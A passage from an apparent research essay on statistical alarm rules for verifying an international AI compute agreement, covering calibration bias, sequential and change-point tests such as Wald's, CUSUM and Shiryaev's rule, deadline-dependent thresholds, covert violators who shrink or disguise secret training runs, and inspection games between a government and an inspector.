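Even after the full correction, the estimated yields of those five explosions averaged about 175 kilotons, with a random error of at most 10. Under a test that allowed only for random error, the 25 kilotons above the limit would have been strong evidence of a violation. But Evernden and Marsh thought that a slightly larger bias or the properties of the local rock could also explain the excess.

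Calibration is the usual remedy for measurement bias. In simulations of reactor monitoring, *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) found that detector bias was one of the most damaging problems and that calibrating against a previous fuel cycle was the most effective way to correct it. In September 1988, a joint American and Soviet experiment let seismologists measure an explosion's yield from its shock wave as well as its seismic waves. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from the seismic waves.

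Parties to an AI agreement could similarly run a job of known size in a declared data center and see what the meters record. Calibrating against past reports is riskier, because a secret run already under way would become part of the baseline.

### Testing for the wrong violation

Wald's test weighs compliance against one particular violation, here a run that adds 4 points to the gap from the first report onward. If a run adds only 2 points, the average score is zero, so the total has no tendency to rise or fall. *Signal Recovery With Multistage Tests And Without Sparsity Constraints* (2022) gives the expected length of the test in this case as |ln α| × |ln β| / σ², where σ² is the variance of the weekly score. With σ² = 1, that is 13.8 weeks. The test detects only about 40% of these smaller runs, although the inspector designed it to detect 95% of 4-point runs. It would detect about 8% of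 runs that add 1 point.

With stricter error targets, a sequential test can take longer than a fixed one. If α and β are both 0.001 and the violation is 2 points, Wald's test runs for 48 weeks on average, while the fixed test ends after 39.

More data from honest weeks does not solve this problem, because the error from misspecifying the violation persists however large the calibration sample is, as Zabolotnii (2026) notes in *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection*. The inspector can instead average the likelihood ratio over a range of possible violations. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) shows that such a mixture adapts the length of the test to the size of the effect, so the test ends early for large violations and runs longer for small ones. The inspector still has to choose the smallest violation it wants to detect,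 and small violations may take longer to detect than the window allows.

### The long runs behind the average

The wait averages 8.4 weeks but can be much longer. About 8% of violations would leave Wald's test undecided after 16 weeks, when the fixed test would already have ended. Within the 13-report window, the sequential test raises an alarm for about 80% of violations, while a fixed test on all 13 reports with the same α detects 90%. The sequential test's alarms mostly come earlier, which is valuable if a response works better when it starts sooner. If the timing of an alarm within the window doesn't matter, the fixed test is better.

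If a test is still undecided at the deadline, evaluations must count the violation as missed. Zabolotnii withdrew results from earlier versions of his paper because he had counted runs without an alarm as detections at the last observation. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on one set of network-intrusion data from 100% to 33%.

An inspector with a deadline can set a maximum number of reports and choose bounds that keep errors acceptable within that limit. Fischer and Ramdas note that clinical trials with interim analyses often do this. The bounds can also change from week to week.

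## Why the threshold falls as a deadline approaches

An inspector that can wait forever should keep its bounds constant, as Wald's test does, while one that must decide today should act at the posterior set by the cost ratio. Most inspectors would be able to look again, but only until the decision window closes. Their threshold changes from one report to the next, and they can calculate it by starting at the deadline and working backward.

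### Working backward

Suppose each period brings one signal, either suspicious or reassuring. The signal is correct 80% of the time, whether or not there is a violation, so each suspicious signal multiplies the odds of a violation by four and each reassuring one divides them by four. Three weekly chip reports together give a signal about this accurate if the inspector notes only whether their average gap is above or below 2 points. As before, F = 1 and M = 4. All thresholds below are posterior probabilities of a violation.

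Let n be the number of signals still to come before the deadline, and Vₙ(p) the lowest expected cost the inspector can achieve with a posterior of p. At the deadline it chooses the cheaper error:

V₀(p) = min{(1 − p)F, pM}.

Before the deadline it can raise an alarm now or wait for another signal:

Vₙ(p) = min{(1 − p)F, kp + E[Vₙ₋₁(p′)]}.

Here p′ is the posterior after the next signal, E is the average over the two possible signals, and k is the loss from each period that a violation continues. This is a Bellman equation. It gives the value of a decision today in terms of the best decision tomorrow, so the inspector can solve it one period at a time.

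Suppose first that k is zero, so a violation does no harm until the deadline passes. At the deadline the threshold is F/(F + M), or 0.2.

With one signal to come, an inspector that waits will act if the signal is suspicious and do nothing if it is reassuring. A compliant party then has a 20% chance of a false alarm, which is a loss of 1, and a violator has a 20% chance of escaping, which is a loss of 4. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected loss is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p from waiting and 1 − p from acting now. The two are equal at p = 0.5. Above 0.5, even a reassuring signal would leave the posterior over 0.2, the threshold when no signals remain, so the inspector would act whatever the signal was and gains nothing by waiting.

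With two signals to come, an inspector close to its threshold will act on the first suspicious signal and hold back only if both are reassuring. The false alarm probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the violator escapes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The expected loss from waiting is 0.36(1 − p) + 0.16p, which equals the expected loss from acting when p = 0.8. With three signals, the probabilities are 0.488 and 0.008, and the threshold is 0.94. Each additional signal multiplies the threshold odds by four, because the inspector should wait as long as a run of reassuring signals could still persuade it not to act.

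The government that saw the 6% gap, starting from a prior of 10%, had a posterior of 0.23. If it could never look again, it should act. With one signal to come, the expected loss is 0.77 from acting and 0.34 from waiting, so the chance to look again reduces the expected loss by 0.43. With three signals to come, the expected loss from waiting is 0.18. This benefit of waiting raises the threshold above 0.2. At any posterior between 0.2 and the threshold, acting is better than never acting, but waiting is better than either.

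When waiting carries no penalty, the inspector never strictly gains by acting early. With three signals to come, it does equally well by acting or waiting at both 0.94 and 0.99. An inspector that believed a violation did no harm before the deadline could collect every signal and decide at the end.

### When a violation does harm every period

Now suppose that a violation does harm from the start, and that each period of it costs 0.4, a tenth of M. The thresholds become much lower far from the deadline:

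| Signals still to come | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm before the deadline | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Loss of 0.4 per period | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When one signal remains, the extra loss adds 0.4p to the expected loss from waiting and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. When two remain, a violation is certain to continue through the first period and has a 20% chance of continuing through the second, so the extra loss adds 0.48p and the threshold is 0.5.

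A third signal hardly helps. An inspector that starts at 0.49 and sees two reassuring signals ends up with a posterior too low for one more suspicious signal to bring it back to 0.2. The third signal is then useless, but waiting for it adds another period of possible harm, so the threshold is slightly lower with three signals to come (0.49) than with two (0.50). With four signals to come it is 0.52, and with no deadline it would be constant at 0.53. The threshold is therefore nearly flat for most of the window, and almost all of the fall comes in the last two steps.

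A simpler rule can do nearly as well as the best one. For a government with a prior of 10%, three signals to come and a loss of 0.4 per period, the best rule has an expected loss of 0.230. A fixed threshold raises the expected loss to 0.274 if it is set at 0.5, and to 0.294 if it is set at 0.2. But if the government used 0.5 until the last decision and then switched to 0.2, it would match the best rule exactly. Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019) found in *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* that fixed and falling thresholds earn similar rewards in most changing environments, which makes a fixed threshold a reasonable default when the details are uncertain. Negotiators could probably set one threshold for most of the window and a lower one for its end without losing much.

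### The theory of known and uncertain deadlines

Gapeev and Peskir (2004), in *The Wiener sequential testing problem with finite horizon*, solved a continuous version of the problem. The evidence is a steady drift hidden in random noise, and each unit of time adds the same amount to the observer's loss whichever hypothesis is true. The observer stops and accepts one hypothesis if the posterior reaches an upper curve, or the other if it reaches a lower curve. The curves approach each other and meet at the deadline, at the posterior where the two errors have the same expected loss. No simple formula describes the curves, but Gapeev and Peskir showed that they are the only solution to a pair of integral equations, which a computer can solve. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* (2015) proves that the best stopping times with a deadline approach those without one as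 the deadline recedes, so a deadline that is far enough away hardly matters.

An inspector would seldom know the deadline this precisely, because it would have to guess how fast a secret run was going. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, let the deadline be random. A wrong answer costs 1, each unit of delay costs c, and missing the deadline costs d. They proved that the two thresholds never move apart, and eventually meet if the deadline is sure to come, as long as two conditions hold:

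- The deadline's hazard must not fall over time. The hazard is the chance that the deadline arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet.
- Missing the deadline must cost at least half as much as a wrong answer. Otherwise an undecided observer might prefer to let time run out, and the range of posteriors at which it keeps waiting could widen.

The proof compares an observer with time t left to one with less. Having more time can only lower the expected loss from waiting, so a posterior that justifies waiting late in the process also justifies waiting earlier.

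In their simulations, each observation was right 55% of the time and the average deadline was 40 periods. When the deadline was more uncertain but had the same average, the thresholds were closer together and began to fall earlier, because the deadline could arrive well before period 40. Raising the penalty for missing the deadline also made the thresholds fall earlier, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. A government that decides a successful breakout would be ten times worse than it had thought should therefore start lowering its threshold sooner, but by much less than a factor of ten.

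The first condition fails when a violation could take one of two very different routes. Suppose a secret run would finish in either 10 weeks or 40, depending on how many chips the violator has hidden. The danger peaks near week 10. If that week passes without a breakout, any run still under way is the slow one, and the inspector again has months to collect evidence. The inspector's threshold should therefore fall before week 10 and rise afterward.

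Frazier and Yu's deadline arrives whether or not the hypothesis is true, while a breakout can happen only if there is a violation. *Stopping problems with an unknown state* (2022) analyzes a test with the second kind of deadline. Under one hypothesis the observer has unlimited time, and under the other a deadline arrives at random, at a constant rate. The observer should stop when the evidence reaches either of two bounds. These bounds stay fixed over time because, with a constant rate, the same evidence gives the observer the same prospects on any day. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) extends the analysis to more general random deadlines that depend on the unknown state.

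The chip example shows the difference between a constant and a rising hazard. Suppose a violation has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, everyone can see when it succeeds, and it causes no harm otherwise. If there is a violation, the expected loss from waiting one more period is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, the same as before. But there is no last moment to act, so the threshold stays at about 0.56 for as long as the inspection lasts. The posterior probability of a violation gradually falls, since each period in which no violation succeeds is slight evidence of compliance.

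Suppose the chance that a violation succeeds before the next signal is 10% with three signals to come, 25% with two and 50% with one, and that a violation not stopped at the final decision is certain to succeed. The thresholds with three, two, one and no signals to come are then 0.48, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, compared with 0.94, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 when the deadline was known and no harm could occur before it. An inspector that can't rule out an early breakout loses most of the value of waiting, even if the latest possible breakout date is the same.

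### When the threshold stays flat or rises

The threshold is guaranteed to fall as the deadline approaches if having more time never makes the inspector worse off, whatever its posterior. The passage of time then only removes opportunities, so the inspector has less reason to wait. This condition holds when waiting carries no penalty, because the inspector can always ignore a signal it doesn't need. It can fail when harm accumulates, because an inspector with a low posterior will not act soon, and a longer window gives a violation more periods in which to do damage.

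If the harm is large, the threshold rises toward the deadline. With a loss of 3 per period instead of 0.4, the threshold is 0.15 with two signals to come, 0.17 with one, and 0.20 at the deadline. An early alarm prevents the most damage, so less evidence is enough to justify it. Delay does similar harm in clinical trials when a good treatment reaches patients late. Leifer and Slud (2002) designed trial stopping rules that penalize correct but late decisions as well as wrong ones.

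The threshold also does not fall if each signal is right only half the time, because such a signal carries no information and waiting for it has no value. If waiting carries no penalty, the threshold is then 0.20 throughout the window. With signals that are right 60% of the time, it falls from 0.46 to 0.36, 0.27 and finally 0.20 as the deadline approaches. Less accurate meters therefore justify acting on weaker evidence early in the window. This is uncomfortable for a compliant party, but waiting would do little to clear it.

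Often nobody knows how informative the signals are. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) describes a series of easy and hard decisions in which the decision maker cannot tell at first which kind it faces. If the evidence is still ambiguous after a long time, the decision is probably hard, and further evidence will be slow to settle it. The best threshold can therefore fall even with no deadline, though it can also stay constant or rise, depending on the mix of easy and hard decisions.

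The threshold can also rise when better evidence is on its way. Suppose the last signal before the deadline comes from a site visit that is right 95% of the time, while earlier signals are right 80% of the time and each period of violation causes a loss of 0.4. The threshold then rises from 0.56 to 0.59 to 0.61 before the visit and falls to 0.20 after it. It rises because the inspector has fewer periods of loss to wait through before the better evidence arrives. After the visit, the inspector has no reason to wait because no more evidence is coming.

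### Whether people lower their thresholds

The officials who apply an alarm rule may not act as the mathematics prescribes. Psychologists have studied how people handle the same problem in decisions that take seconds. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, asked 21 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Participants had unlimited time in one condition and 1.4 seconds in the other, where the penalty for missing the deadline was ten times the penalty for a wrong answer.

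With the deadline, the median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. Slower responses were less accurate than faster ones, and the difference was much larger than without a deadline. By the deadline, estimated accuracy had fallen to 50%, no better than guessing. A falling threshold predicts this pattern. A lower fixed threshold would also have sped people up, but their slowest answers would still have rested on as much evidence as their fastest.

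Murphy and colleagues also estimated the policy that would have earned participants the most. It kept the threshold flat for a while and lowered it steeply near the end. The participants lowered theirs at a nearly constant rate. If officials did the same, they would raise too many alarms in the middle of the window, when waiting still had most of its value.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) compared fixed and falling thresholds on data from humans and other primates in three kinds of task. Fixed thresholds fit the data better overall, although the result seemed to depend on the procedure and on how much practice the subjects had. Many experiments of this type set no deadline, so people may have had little reason to lower their thresholds.

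*The Role of Passing Time in Decision-Making* (2020) tested that explanation with three experiments designed to make falling thresholds the best policy. Thresholds fell most when people faced deadlines, and less when they were told to be quick. They did not fall when people were asked to earn as much as possible per unit of time, even though falling thresholds would have helped them do it. People seem to respond more readily to a visible deadline than to a calculation showing that delay lowers their reward. If an agreement leaves inspectors to infer the deadline, they may therefore use a fixed threshold in practice.

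These studies mostly infer the threshold by fitting a model to response times, and different models can fit the same data. Malhotra and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people the evidence one piece at a time, so they knew exactly how much each person had seen before deciding. In six experiments, people adjusted the slope of their thresholds in the direction that would earn them more, but they often lowered their thresholds over time even when a constant threshold was best. A slope that was somewhat too steep reduced their rewards only slightly.

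Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, showed participants the evidence as a pigeon wandering toward one of two piles of seeds. One group of 60 participants had no deadline on individual decisions, and their thresholds drifted down only slightly. Another group knew that the quality of the evidence would change partway through each decision. They tended to shift their thresholds at that point in the direction that would earn them more, but the correlations were modest (0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it got worse).

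These participants each decided alone, made the same choice many times, and soon learned whether they were right. A government might face its decision once, after weeks of argument between agencies, and never learn the truth. The experiments give some reason to write the alarm rule down in advance, since people under pressure lower their standards whether or not doing so is optimal. But the experiments can't show how far a committee would depart from the best rule.

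### Whether a falling threshold is fair

A compliant party could object that lowering the threshold punishes it for the inspector's slowness. A posterior of 0.3 brings no response early in the window but triggers an alarm at the end, even though the party has done nothing in the meantime to look guiltier. Faster inspectors or better meters might have cleared it in time. In the example with a 10% prior, three signals and a loss of 0.4 per period, a compliant party has a 10.4% chance of a false alarm. More than half of that risk comes at the final decision, where a posterior of only 0.31 triggers the alarm.

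The low threshold at the deadline is set by how harmful false alarms and missed violations are, and an inspector with no chance to look again would have to use it from the start. Waiting protects the compliant party, because the same inspector, if it had to decide after the first signal, would raise an alarm against 20% of compliant parties and miss 20% of violators. With three signals, it makes each error only 10.4% of the time. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 to the end would cut false alarms further, to 4%, but the inspector would miss 36% of violators.

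The threshold also depends on how soon the violation would succeed, rather than how long the inspector has been working. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models drivers deciding whether to turn left across oncoming traffic this way. The evidence a driver needs shrinks toward zero as the oncoming car's arrival gets closer. A driver who starts looking late has less time to decide, because the car still arrives at the same time. Similarly, wasting a month does not raise an inspector's threshold at the deadline, because an unanswered violation would do just as much harm.

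This defense is weaker when the inspector could have avoided the delay. If an inspectorate leaves reports unread for a month and then acts on a posterior of 0.3, raising an alarm may be the best choice left, but a compliant party still has a legitimate grievance. Raising the threshold to protect that party would let more violators through, which seems the wrong remedy. An agreement could set time limits for analyzing reports, or require the inspector to compensate the accused party for false alarms that follow its own delays. It could also use reversible responses for late alarms on weak evidence, provided they still work in the time left.

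The inspected party also has some control over the delay. A compliant government that expects the threshold to fall can offer extra meter readings or an early site visit while the threshold is still high. If the threshold stayed at 0.5 until the window closed, a violator could gain just by keeping the evidence ambiguous until an alarm came too late to matter.

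## Detecting a violation whose start is unknown

The inspector in these examples could count the signals left before the deadline because it knew when any violation would have begun. A real inspector rarely knows that. The other government may have complied for three years and started cheating last month, or it may never cheat.

Wald's test is poorly suited to detecting a violation that starts late. The test ends once the inspected party is cleared, usually after about six honest weeks. If the inspector kept the total running, evidence of a later violation would first have to offset the evidence of compliance from all the honest weeks before it.

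Statisticians call this problem change detection. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) describes observations that follow one distribution up to an unknown moment and a different one afterward. After each observation, the inspector either raises an alarm or keeps watching, and never clears the party for good. Two averages replace α and β. The first is the average time before a false alarm if the party always complies. The second is the average delay, measured as the number of reports from the start of a violation to the alarm. Setting a higher trigger for the alarm lengthens both.

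### CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, makes one change to Wald's running total: the total can never fall below zero. If Zₙ is the log likelihood ratio of week n's report, then

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), with W₀ = 0,

and the inspector raises an alarm when W reaches a trigger h. Whenever W is above zero, it equals the log likelihood ratio for the most suspicious starting week the violation could have had.

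Albert Shiryaev's rule uses a prior for the start instead. Let p be the chance that a violation begins in a given week if none has begun yet. Zabolotnii gives the rule in a form that updates the odds of a violation each week:

new odds = (old odds + p) / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio of the new report.

The inspector raises an alarm when the posterior passes a fixed threshold.

In the example below, a secret run starts in week 5 and produces the same seven gaps as in the example of Wald's test. The last column uses p = 0.002, or about a 10% chance of a violation starting each year.

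| Week | Gap | Score | CUSUM | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5% | −1.75 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 3% | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| 3 | −2% | −1.00 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 6% | +1.00 | 1.00 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 3% | +0.25 | 1.25 | 2.0% |
| 7 | −1% | −0.75 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 9% | +1.75 | 2.25 | 7% |
| 9 | 5% | +0.75 | 3.00 | 14% |
| 10 | 4% | +0.50 | 3.50 | 21% |
| 11 | 7% | +1.25 | 4.75 | 48% |

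With a trigger of 4.4, which gives a compliant party an average of one false alarm every ten years, CUSUM raises an alarm in week 11. Wald's total, started in week 1, would have reached 2.00 by then, less than half its threshold. An inspector using Shiryaev's rule with a posterior threshold of 0.2 would have acted in week 10.

CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule are optimal in different senses. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, credit Gary Lorden with showing in 1971 that CUSUM is close to the best test when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that it is exactly the best. For a given time between false alarms, no other test has a shorter average delay in the worst case, taken over both the week the violation starts and the reports before it. Shiryaev's rule minimizes the expected loss when a false alarm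 causes a fixed loss and each week of delay causes another. Its threshold stays constant as long as p does.

CUSUM suits an agreement whose parties cannot settle on a value for p. As p approaches zero, Shiryaev's rule becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts test, which also needs no prior. This test adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting weeks, while CUSUM uses only the largest. Polunchenko and colleagues tried both on real network traffic during an attack, and the Shiryaev–Roberts test raised the alarm sooner, but one attack is too little evidence to choose between them.

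### What rare false alarms cost

Lorden also found how the two averages are related when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / D.

With D = 0.5 a week, allowing one false alarm in ten years (520 weeks) means a detection delay of about 12.5 weeks. To cut the delay to four weeks, the inspector would have to accept a false alarm about every seven weeks.

The relation holds in the limit, and it is too pessimistic for these reports. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give a finer pair of approximations, due to Khan. For normal noise they are

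time between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / D,

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / D.

The formulas ignore overshoot, so in practice the inspector can set the trigger about 1.2 lower than h and get almost the same averages.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay by Lorden's relation | Delay by Khan's formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 weeks | 4.0 weeks | 2.1 weeks |
| 30 weeks | 6.8 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 1 year | 7.9 weeks | 4.9 weeks |
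| 10 years | 12.5 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| 100 years | 17.1 weeks | 13.7 weeks |

With a four-week delay, false alarms therefore occur every 30 weeks rather than every seven. That is still far too often if each alarm brings sanctions.

In the lower rows, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about four and a half weeks to the average delay. Inspectors who watch 100 data centers and want one false alarm a year in total need the bottom row's false-alarm rate at each site. At that rate, detection takes more reports on average than the 13 that arrive in time during a 20-week run.

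The average time to a false alarm also doesn't show when false alarms are likely to occur. Sokolov and colleagues point out that a test could run for a long time without a false alarm, then become likely to raise one very soon, and still have a good average. They prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm over the next m observations, given that none has occurred so far. For CUSUM the two limits are nearly equivalent, because the time to a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed. A ten-year average then means a 9.5% chance of a false alarm in any one year and a 63% chance over ten years. Negotiators may find the yearly figure easier to judge.

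### Detection within a fixed window

Minimizing the average delay is the wrong aim if a late alarm is worthless. Sokolov and colleagues give the example of a threat that has already hit its target. With a trigger set for one false alarm in ten years, CUSUM has an average delay of 9.2 weeks, but it catches just over four in five runs within the 13-report window and only about one in eight within a four-report window. The unknown start accounts for the difference between these rates and the 95% and 34% that a test given the start time would catch, with the same chance of a false alarm over the window.

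Bojdecki proposed maximizing the probability that the alarm comes within a set time of the change, and counting any alarm outside that window as a failure. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) traces the idea from his work, which used a prior for when the change occurs, to later versions that limit the false alarm rate instead.

Engineers have developed simpler tests for changes that last only a short time. A window-limited CUSUM considers only starting points within the last M reports. A moving-average test adds up the scores of exactly the last M reports. Sokolov and colleagues compared these tests on simulated data with a signal strength of 1, the same as in the chip reports. The violations lasted five to ten observations, with each length weighted equally, and a detection counted only if it came before the violation ended. The moving-average test in this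 table uses an adjusted threshold for the first few observations, before its window is full.

| Chance of a false alarm per 10 reports | Average time between false alarms | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 weeks | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| 2% | 500 weeks | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 weeks | 13% | 17% | 17% |

The choice of test changes the detection rate by only a few percentage points, while the tolerance for false alarms changes it by 60. Negotiators should focus mostly on the false alarm rate and the quality of the meters. Longer violations are easier to catch. When violations lasted seven to 15 observations and the chance of a false alarm was 2% per 15 reports, every test caught between 65% and 68% of them.

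### Why short windows favor short memories

If an alarm counts only when it is raised on the first affected report, the best test is a Shewhart test, which is applied to each report separately and raises an alarm when that report's likelihood ratio passes a fixed threshold. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, proved that it maximizes the probability of immediate detection for a given time between false alarms. The proof also covers changes that last for only one observation. CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule are no longer optimal when a change is temporary.

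Even the best test may perform poorly. If the inspector allows one false alarm in ten years, the Shewhart test in the chip reports triggers at a gap of 11.6% and catches 3% of runs on their first report. To catch 87%, the inspector would have to cut the noise from 4 percentage points to 1.

Tajer and Heydari extended the result to longer windows. If an alarm succeeds only on one of the first two affected reports, the rule that performs best on average uses the last two reports. An alarm this week succeeds if the violation began this week or last week, so the rule adds the likelihood ratios for those two starts. It leaves out earlier starts because an alarm for them would now be too late. In general, the best rule uses as many of the latest reports as the window contains.

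The alarm threshold in these rules also changes with the latest reports. A suspicious report this week will still be useful next week, which gives the inspector a reason to wait. Computing this threshold exactly is practical only for windows of two or three reports. Tajer and Heydari show that a constant threshold is nearly as good once the window is much longer than ln(time between false alarms)/D, and that detection then becomes almost certain. In the chip example, that length is 12.5 weeks, so a 13-report window is only slightly longer.

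A long memory has a second disadvantage. The more starting weeks a test considers, the more chances honest noise has to look like a violation, and the higher the inspector must set the trigger to compensate. In Sokolov and colleagues' simulations, a standard five-report moving average with a log likelihood ratio threshold of 3.7 gave one false alarm per 545 observations. At that false alarm rate, the three kinds of test compare as follows in the chip example, if CUSUM stands at zero when the run begins:

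| Test | Likelihood ratio needed | Caught on the first report | Caught within five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 11 | 3% | 13% |
| Five-report moving average | 40 | 1% | at least 30% |
| CUSUM | 87 | almost none | about 23% |

Each of the first two tests does best when the window is as long as the span of data the test uses. CUSUM does better than both when violations last longer, and the inspector doesn't have to guess the window's length to use it. An inspector who is unsure how fast a secret run would go could use a short moving average alongside a CUSUM, with stricter triggers on both to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

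These rules give no value to an alarm raised after the window, so they suit detecting a single training run better than detecting secret research that produces benefits gradually.

### Violators who adapt to the test

A violator who knows the test can choose when to start, but this helps little against CUSUM. Its total never falls below zero, so years of compliance cannot offset later evidence of a violation. The delays above already assume the least favorable moment for detection, when the total is at zero.

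Choosing the size of the violation helps the violator much more. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studied an adversary who knows the required time between false alarms and makes the change smaller as that time gets longer. Ramtin and colleagues solved the harder case of separate observations, such as weekly reports. They call an adversary covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than with its logarithm. When the noise is normal, the adversary stays covert by shrinking the change to about one standard deviation divided by the square root of that time.

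With one false alarm in 520 weeks, that is a shift of about 0.18 points in the chip reports. By their formula, even a CUSUM designed for exactly this shift would take about 290 weeks to detect it. But a violator that cautious would also need more than 400 weeks to collect the computing that the original run used in 20. The table shows less extreme choices, all with one false alarm in ten years:

| Extra gap each week | Time to finish the run | Delay if CUSUM is designed for 4 points | Delay if CUSUM is designed for the actual gap |
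|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 20 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 2 points | 40 weeks | 31 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 1 point | 80 weeks | 100 weeks | 66 weeks |
| 0.6 points | 133 weeks | 184 weeks | 117 weeks |

If the inspector designs its test only for 4-point runs, a violator who diverts 1 point a week will finish before the average alarm time. A test designed for the smaller gap would, on average, raise the alarm only 14 weeks before the violator finishes. Using several CUSUMs, each designed for a different size, would cover more of these cases, but each would need a higher trigger.

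Ramtin and colleagues also measured the total damage before detection, which here is the extra gap multiplied by the delay. The maximum damage grows with the square root of the average time between false alarms. If that average is ten years, a patient violator does best at around 0.6 points a week and can expect to divert about 70 point-weeks before the alarm, nearly twice what it would get at 4 points. The full run needs 80. If the average is 100 years, it can expect about 220, enough for almost three runs. Making false alarms rarer therefore gives a violator in a hurry only a few more weeks, but lets a patient one divert much more.

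If anything, these figures overstate the inspector's ability to detect a violation. They assume independent errors and unbiased meters, but a constant bias of 1 point would be larger than the whole signal from a 0.6-point violation. On the other hand, a violator who takes two or three years to produce a model may find that it is no longer worth having.

The inspected party may also influence the evidence. Budkuley and Choudhari (2026), in *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, model a sender who designs signals and a receiver who must use them to detect a change. In their example, an investment fund controls the data a rating agency sees and wants to delay the discovery that an asset has failed. The receiver knows how the signals work and updates its beliefs correctly, but the sender can still gain by designing signals that steer those beliefs.

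The same logic would apply to a government that designs its own reporting system. Suppose the inspector's prior probability of a violation is 0.3 and it raises an alarm when its posterior reaches 0.2, so it would raise one if there were no reports. The government designs reports that expose 42% of violations outright and otherwise leave the posterior just under 0.2. The inspector then raises no alarm seven times in eight and misses 58% of violations, even though it reads the reports correctly.

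Budkuley and Choudhari let the receiver pay for extra checks, such as a forensic audit, and argue that this can only lower the best result the sender can achieve, but they do not estimate by how much. An agreement that fixes the report format and gives inspectors the right to take extra readings would leave the inspected party less room to design its own evidence.

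## When the probability of a violation is itself a choice

The examples so far took the prior probability of a violation as given, at 10%, 1%, or 0.2% a week. But when the inspected party is a government that reacts to the alarm rule, the prior and the rule depend on each other. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

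### A game with both kinds of error

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, solved a game of this kind for nuclear plants. The inspected party decides once whether to violate. The inspector sees a noisy measurement but not the decision, and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Timing plays no part. In each cell of the table, the inspector's payoff comes first:

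| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| **No alarm** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Alarm** | −e, −h | −a, −b |

An unanswered violation is the worst outcome for the inspector and the best for the inspected party. Payoffs are scaled so that the inspector loses 1 and the inspected party gains 1 in that case. In a false alarm, the inspector loses e and the inspected party loses h. When a violation is caught, the inspector loses a and the inspected party loses b. Both e and a lie between 0 and 1, and h is smaller than b, so an alarm hurts a violator more than a compliant party. In the earlier notation, F is e and M is 1 − a.

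Avenhaus and Zamir also mention the assumption that e is smaller than a, because a caught violation is a failure of the safeguards while a false alarm is only an inconvenience. This assumption may not hold for an AI agreement that a false alarm could destroy, but the solution doesn't depend on it.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspected party were certain to comply, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would never raise one, and the party could then violate safely. If the party were certain to violate, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and the party would do better to comply and lose h instead of b. In equilibrium, the party therefore violates with some probability q between 0 and 1, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

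The argument fails if an alarm harms the innocent as much as the guilty. Avenhaus and Zamir assume this in a two-period version of the game and find a second equilibrium, "open conflict," in which the party always cheats and the inspector always raises the alarm. Kirstein's doping model has a similar "tyrannic" equilibrium, in which the official punishes the athlete whatever the test shows, so the athlete has no reason not to dope. A response to a suspected training run should therefore do less harm to a government that turns out to be innocent than to a guilty one, because otherwise the government gains nothing by complying.

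### Solving the game

The inspected party's expected payoff is −hα if it complies and β − b(1 − β) if it violates. It is willing to mix only if the two are equal, which requires

β(α*) = (b − hα*) / (1 + b).

Here β(α) is the trade-off curve for the best available test. The curve starts above the line on the right-hand side and ends below it, crossing it once, and the crossing point determines both error rates. If the inspector missed more violations than this, the inspected party would always cheat. If the inspector missed fewer, the inspected party would never cheat, and the inspector would be raising false alarms with no benefit.

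The inspector's expected loss is (1 − q)eα + q[a + (1 − a)β(α)]. Raising α slightly adds false alarms and removes misses. The crossing point is the inspector's best choice only if these two effects cancel there, which gives

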